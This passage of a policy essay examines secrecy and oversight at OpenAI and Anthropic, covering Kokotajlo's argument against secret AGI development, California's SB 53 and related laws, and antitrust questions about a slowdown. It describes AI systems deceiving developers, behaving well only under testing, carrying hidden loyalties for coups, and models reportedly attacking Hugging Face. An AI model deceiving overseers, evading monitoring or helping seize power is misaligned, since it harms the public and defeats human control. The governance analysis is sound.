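California's attorney general might have to act for all of humanity, but was also bargaining for the state. The agreement opens with praise for OpenAI's contribution to California's jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters there. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares to the public.

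Outsiders may not know whether an attorney general is acting, and investigators often have good reasons not to tell them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation.

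Anthropic was never a charity and has no comparable agreement with an attorney general. Only its stockholders can sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit. Before Anthropic listed, they needed 2% of the shares to do so, which at a $1.5 trillion valuation would be

0.02 × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion.

Holding $2 million worth of stock is now enough to bring such a case. Going public therefore made it far easier to sue, though not to win. Stockholders might also sue because they think Anthropic has been too cautious.

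### The six tests

Both companies need to hide the dangerous details of what their models can do, but they have much less need to hide their rules. Publishing Anthropic's trust agreement or the contract behind OpenAI's veto would not help anyone make a weapon. The GPT-6.1 Astra case also suggests that a company can announce a halt and outline its reasons without making the danger worse.

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on authorisation, because two elected attorneys general examined its structure and obtained public conditions. But they didn't approve any rules about what the safety committee may keep secret. Anthropic designed its trust privately, within the general limits of Delaware law. It disclosed a good deal in its prospectus about who would be in charge, but investors can consent only to risks to their own money.

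OpenAI has the clearer check on a release. Kolter's committee can block one and has formally delayed models at least twice. But its members belong to a charity that profits from the company, and they may lack the staff to question what the company tells them. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, but they would have to act through the directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company accepts embedded evaluators. They could help outsiders see more, but it is unclear whether they could stop a release. Neither company has an outsider who sees everything and can halt a release.

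Neither company is known to reserve a place for someone who opposes a release. Christiano and Kolter can raise objections at OpenAI's board meetings, and Anthropic's trust could appoint a determined critic as a director. Because neither company publishes how its directors vote on safety, outsiders would not know if a critic was repeatedly outvoted.

Both boards presumably keep minutes, but neither company has publicly committed to releasing its safety decisions by a set date. The public learned of Kolter's two delays because a competitor sued OpenAI and he had to testify. OpenAI's annual report would be an obvious place to list such decisions, with dangerous details removed.

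At OpenAI, the Foundation can remove the company's directors, but nobody outside the Foundation can easily remove its own directors. At Anthropic, the trust can remove four directors, while the founders control the other three seats and, together with the employees, can apparently overrule the trust. Once the founders' special share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so stockholders will not be able to replace them all at once. Both companies can withdraw a model that they run on their own systems, but they can't undo an attack it has already carried out or recover a dangerous method a user has already copied.

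## Secret development of superhuman AI

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's directors can stop a release, but a company can use a powerful model without releasing it. Its staff can have the model write software, run experiments or design a better model, and outsiders may never learn how capable the original model is. The leading companies already have models stronger than the ones they sell, and a few people in each company decide how to use them.

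No company has announced an AI that beats the best people at every kind of intellectual work, so this case is partly a forecast. But several governments have already made rules about unreleased models, and a group of subscribers has sued four companies for agreeing that AI should slow down.

### The case against building it in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that the public then learned of new AI abilities three to nine months after a company first had them. He expects companies to wait longer to disclose them once AI can do most of their research, because their leaders will fear competitors, a public backlash and a government that might shut them down.

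Even an unchanged delay would matter more by then. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes research ten times faster. In a six-month delay the company would make

6 × 10 = 60 months

of progress at the old pace, so the public would be arguing about a system five years out of date.

Kokotajlo thinks secret development is unsafe because only a few dozen people would be checking whether the newest systems can be trusted. Most flaws in an AI show up as mistakes, which staff can fix. The dangerous flaws are the ones that make the AI keep people from noticing them. For instance, a model might have goals its makers didn't intend and behave well only during tests. If the company relies on that model for its research and security, one such flaw could cause a catastrophe.

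Suppose that each expert who studies the model has a 2% chance of noticing the flaw. If 30 experts work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

With 300 experts, the chance of finding the flaw is more than 99%. The real gain would be smaller, since experts share blind spots, and extra people don't help if no existing method can detect the flaw. But 30 colleagues who use the same tools probably share more blind spots than 300 strangers do.

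The ethical half of the argument applies even if the AI works perfectly. A few executives and officials would decide whether it may lie for the greater good, and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagree. Technical skill doesn't qualify anyone to answer such questions for everybody else, as Dahl argued about nuclear weapons. The same people could also tell the AI to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo describes a less dramatic temptation, in which leaders who had taken reckless risks might worry about being put on trial if they gave up power, and ask the AI how to avoid it.

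He expects the White House to know about the project, but doesn't find this reassuring. A president who has already agreed to keep the secret will tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor. The president also won't have the expertise to judge the company's safety claims, and each expert consulted is another person who might leak.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse. If a company announced a breakthrough, its rivals would speed up, and the least careful company might win. He now thinks the rivals are already going about as fast as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does, much as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did.

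His other reason concerns power. He had believed that the best protection against bad people with superhuman AI was for good people to build it first, but he came to think the situation would be chaotic enough to tempt good people too.

The claim about rivals is the weakest part of this argument. In September 2026 the heads of four leading companies publicly supported slowing down, which suggests that each could go slower if the others did. If so, news of a breakthrough might still make them speed up. But companies can hardly agree on a pace if each is hiding its progress, so their support for slowing down is also a reason to be open with one another.

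Kokotajlo proposes a compromise between secrecy and publishing everything. The public would know what the best systems can do, and could read and criticise the company's argument that they are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would be able to use every model the company uses internally, under heavy monitoring. Employees could criticise the safety argument in public without asking permission. The company would keep its models' weights secret, because a thief could use these numbers to run a copy.

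### What openness could cost

If a company reveals how good its unreleased model is, thieves learn that the model is worth stealing. This is a fair objection to publishing details of security, but the most capable thieves work for foreign intelligence agencies and probably already know the model is worth stealing. Kokotajlo thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this risk.

Misuse is a more serious problem for his plan. If one in a thousand of his ten thousand researchers had bad intentions, that would be

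10,000 × 0.001 = 10 people.

Monitoring might catch most of them, but even one could be too many if the model can help make a plague. If the seven directors adopted the plan, they would have to block the model's most dangerous abilities for nearly all the researchers. Those researchers would then be testing a somewhat different model from the one the staff use. The plan is better suited to searching for hidden goals than to studying weapons.

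Disclosure also takes time, because outsiders need weeks to read a safety argument and test a model. A company whose AI is improving quickly may have a better model before they finish. But unlike people facing the fire in Locke's example, the company knows months ahead that it will face these decisions, so it could arrange the review before it trains the model.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objects instead that openness would leave the power where it is. Whoever chooses the AI's goals controls what happens, and if the developers tell the president, he may take over that choice. The commenter adds that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity into instructions for an AI. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, but he thinks they would hear better arguments and find it harder to seize power unnoticed. That is a real improvement,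 but a modest one for a plan that would require so much of companies.

### The broadest authority available

People inside a secret project need a rule for decisions they can't tell everyone about. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposes that they seek as broad and legitimate an authority for their decisions as circumstances allow. For a risk to the whole world, he would ideally consult the legislature, the public and people in other countries.

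He accepts that consultation must have limits, because it takes time and can leak information to enemies. But he thinks officials who cite enemies as a reason not to consult should have a specific threat in mind, based on current intelligence. He also suggests asking people about hypothetical situations before they become real. Last year, when they had no secret to give away, the seven directors could have asked a legislature what a company should do if its model found a way to kill millions of people.

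At the very least, Saunders wants people with no conflict of interest to take part. He counts shareholders as conflicted, but also people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because he thinks they can't be trusted to think critically about how it might fail. This would rule out relying on a company's own safety team, however sincere.

"As broad as the circumstances allow" is vague, and a director who wants secrecy can always describe the circumstances as difficult. The principle still requires the group keeping the secret to justify it. A group that has told nobody must explain why it couldn't tell a regulator, and one that has told a regulator must explain why it couldn't tell the legislature.

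### Who would refuse an order?

Past secret groups needed many people to carry out their decisions, and those people could refuse or leak. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google let the Maven contract lapse and abandoned Dragonfly. Kokotajlo expects that a project to build superhuman AI would need fewer people than either, because the AI would do much of the work.

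OpenAI's staff used the same power to bring Altman back in 2023, and they succeeded because the company could not operate without them. If AI had been able to do their jobs, the directors could have let them leave. Employees don't always use this power wisely, but a leader who depends on hundreds of people has to keep most of them willing to work.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine how this dependence could disappear in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three routes:

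- Leaders replace officials, soldiers or employees with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Someone with access to an AI's training gives it a hidden loyalty, and other institutions then adopt it without knowing.
- A small group keeps for itself an AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or developing weapons.

Secrecy helps with all three routes, and the second is impossible without it. The routes also depend on how much work people have handed over to AI, because a general whose soldiers are all human still has to persuade them. The danger therefore grows gradually as institutions adopt AI, which gives them time to set limits if they can tell how loyal and capable the systems are.

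These routes could entrench a group in power in a way that none of the earlier cases could have. Attlee's ministers hid their atomic bomb programme from Parliament, but voters still removed them four years later, without knowing what it had cost. A group whose AI ran the police and counted the votes might never face an election that could remove it.

### Can the AI itself refuse?

One of the Forethought report's remedies is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. Anthropic has tried to do this. In the published constitution for its AI model, Claude, the company compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It also tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", as Abiri (2026) recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*.

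This could restore some of the protection that human staff provide, but the constitution covers Anthropic's general models and not all of its specialised ones. The company told *Time* that models for the American military would not necessarily have the same training. Anthropic also writes the constitution and can change it, so if its leaders were trying to seize power, they could train a version of Claude without the rule. Outsiders would need a way to check that the company had trained its models as it said, including those it never releases.

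Abiri, a law professor, objects more generally that publishing a rule doesn't give a company the right to make it. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company. But he thinks legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, which shouldn't depend on the courage of one chief executive.

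### The oversight committee in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo published with four others in 2025, shows how a committee could fail in two ways. In the story, researchers at a company called OpenBrain find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is deceiving them. After a whistleblower tells a newspaper, the government creates an oversight committee of company leaders and officials, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence of deception is suggestive but inconclusive, and a Chinese project is close behind.

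The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee stops using Agent-4, brings in outside experts and builds a safer system.

The second committee makes the better decision, but whoever commands the safer system could rule the country, so its members fear one another. They agree that the AI will obey only the committee as a whole, and they order it to stop any member from seizing power. These measures protect the members from each other but don't protect anyone else from the committee.

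The story is not evidence that any of this will happen, since its writers chose both endings. The commenter who criticised Kokotajlo's essay calls it "incredibly fantastical" to think that such a struggle would end with humanity having a real say. The committee, which exists only because somebody leaked, is still a useful example of a group that decides well without any right to decide.

### Telling officials but not the public

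Confidential reporting is a middle course between secrecy and the openness Kokotajlo favors. A company tells a public authority about its unreleased models, and the authority keeps the details confidential. California and New York have passed laws of this kind, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a similar law. The European Union has a code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI.

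| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| Internal use | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments, normally every three months | Much the same | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, but the main report is due when the model enters the EU market |
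| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who reads the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents | No special protection in DWT's summary | Companies promise not to retaliate |

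The New York details come from the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In both states the rules on internal use apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. The EU code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these models began in August 2025. Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the Act, which set August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing those duties.

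SB 53 comes close to the kind of law Thompson's argument requires, because a legislature has openly debated which AI secrets companies may keep and whom they must tell. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) restricts access to the reports on internal use to officials who need to know, and exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 they must also publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

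However, the officials depend on the company's summary of an assessment that it designed and carried out itself, so they rely on much the same briefing as the directors. SB 53 doesn't let them test the model or order the company to stop using it. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the rules on internal use.

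In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a first step. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be useless, but that waiting is also dangerous. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while the state collects evidence for better rules. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to get better at checking what companies tell it. Cuéllar, the former trustee who now works for Anthropic, co-wrote the paper.

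### The incident that nobody had to report

The first big test of SB 53, California's first AI safety law, went badly. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a company must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophe only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

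OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This was a considerable change for a company that had opposed the law, although the extension would also bind competitors that might not have disclosed such an attack.

In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed independent testing throughout training and use, and wider incident reporting. The state would also be able to order an immediate shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals would address most of the complaints about SB 53, but they are not law.

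Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that new laws in California normally take effect the following January, and that one that takes effect sooner usually needs a two-thirds vote. The US Justice Department also has a task force targeting state AI laws. A company whose research is speeding up could build several generations of models before any of the proposals apply to it.

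### Which employees may speak?

Reports written by companies are more trustworthy if employees can safely contradict them. Saunders says that when he left OpenAI, the company was asking departing staff to sign secret agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares worth millions of dollars. He points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting safety adviser and then pressured that person to stay silent. OpenAI withdrew these terms after they became public.

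SB 53 now forbids AI companies to retaliate against certain employees who warn of a catastrophic danger, whether they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. Large companies must also provide a channel for anonymous internal complaints and show the complaints to their directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a complaint.

The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for this. An older state law still protects other employees who report that a company has broken the law, so "illusion" is a little harsh. But an engineer who discovers an AI's hidden loyalty while fixing something else could have no protection under either law, because the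 loyalty may be very dangerous without being illegal.

None of these protections covers telling a newspaper. That is reasonable when the information is a method of making weapons, since officials can act on it without publishing it, but it is a weakness if the officials are helping to keep the secret, as Kokotajlo fears. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting whistleblowers choose between state and federal authorities, which different parties often control.

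### May rivals agree to slow down?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that this was an illegal agreement among competitors. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

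Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and for good reason. Amodei had expected this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, which he said officials wouldn't need to join. Altman replied that companies could begin safety work without an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley had already said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

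The plaintiffs' lead lawyer says private agreements between profit-making companies should not control AI safety, which is a stronger point than the price of a subscription. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. A slowdown could save lives, but the companies could also use one to protect their lead over smaller rivals, and outsiders who couldn't hear the discussion would struggle to tell which they were doing.

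If the seven directors warned their competitor that its next model might produce a weapon, both companies would still be free to decide what to do. Sharing information this way is the natural remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and there is a good case for allowing it in private. An agreement about how fast to develop AI is different because it affects everyone who might gain or suffer from AI. A waiver that let companies make such agreements with no official present would create another closed group with no outside check. An official in the room could keep the technical details secret and still report what the companies had agreed.

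So far the US government has handled this informally. President Trump first threatened companies that slowed down. At the end of September he had their leaders sign a voluntary accord that endorses regular meetings about safety standards. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, calls this a "soft antitrust waiver" and notes that the administration can still prosecute cooperation it dislikes. Companies therefore know that the president tolerates their meetings for now, but they can't be sure the meetings are legal.

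OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up their own body to coordinate testing and incident reports, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a government agency supervises the stockbrokers' organisation, but nobody would supervise this one.

### The six tests

Companies have a strong case for hiding a model's weights and any method it finds for making weapons. They have a much weaker case for hiding how capable their best model is, or that they are using it to build the next one. That case depends mostly on the claim that rivals would speed up if they knew, but the same rivals say they want to slow down together. A shortage of time doesn't justify this secrecy either, since a company can arrange outside review before it starts training.

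SB 53 properly authorises some secrets, because California's elected legislature decided in public that companies could report them confidentially. That legislature doesn't represent people outside California. Nobody has authorised a company to build superhuman AI in secret. In a poll that Austin cites, 86% of Americans want independent safety standards even if these slow AI down. Anthropic showed that companies can consult the public in 2023, when about a thousand Americans helped to write principles for an AI. Only about half of their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own.

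No outsider can currently both see everything a company does with its unreleased models and stop it. The officials who receive reports in California read summaries, and can do little in response except ask for a fine. The state's November proposals would come much closer to giving outsiders both abilities.

Greater secrecy is likely to reduce dissent within a project, because a leader who fears leaks will leave out the people most likely to object. Dissent can also decline without anyone planning it. When OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models, Saunders and several colleagues argued that the company should promise not to release the most dangerous ones. OpenAI agreed, but he writes that many or all of those who argued for this later left the company.

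SB 53 makes companies keep the unedited versions of their published safety documents for five years, so there will be some record. It sets no date for releasing them or the confidential reports. If a company's AI advises its leaders on important decisions, a complete record would also have to include their questions and its answers.

Today investors, courts, voters and employees can remove the people who run AI companies, though none of them can do so easily. Superhuman AI could weaken all these checks at once if its owners no longer needed staff, outside money or public consent. Outsiders could switch off a dangerous system only if they knew it existed and someone would carry out the order. Laws about who may command such a system will do little good if legislatures pass them after its owners can safely ignore them.
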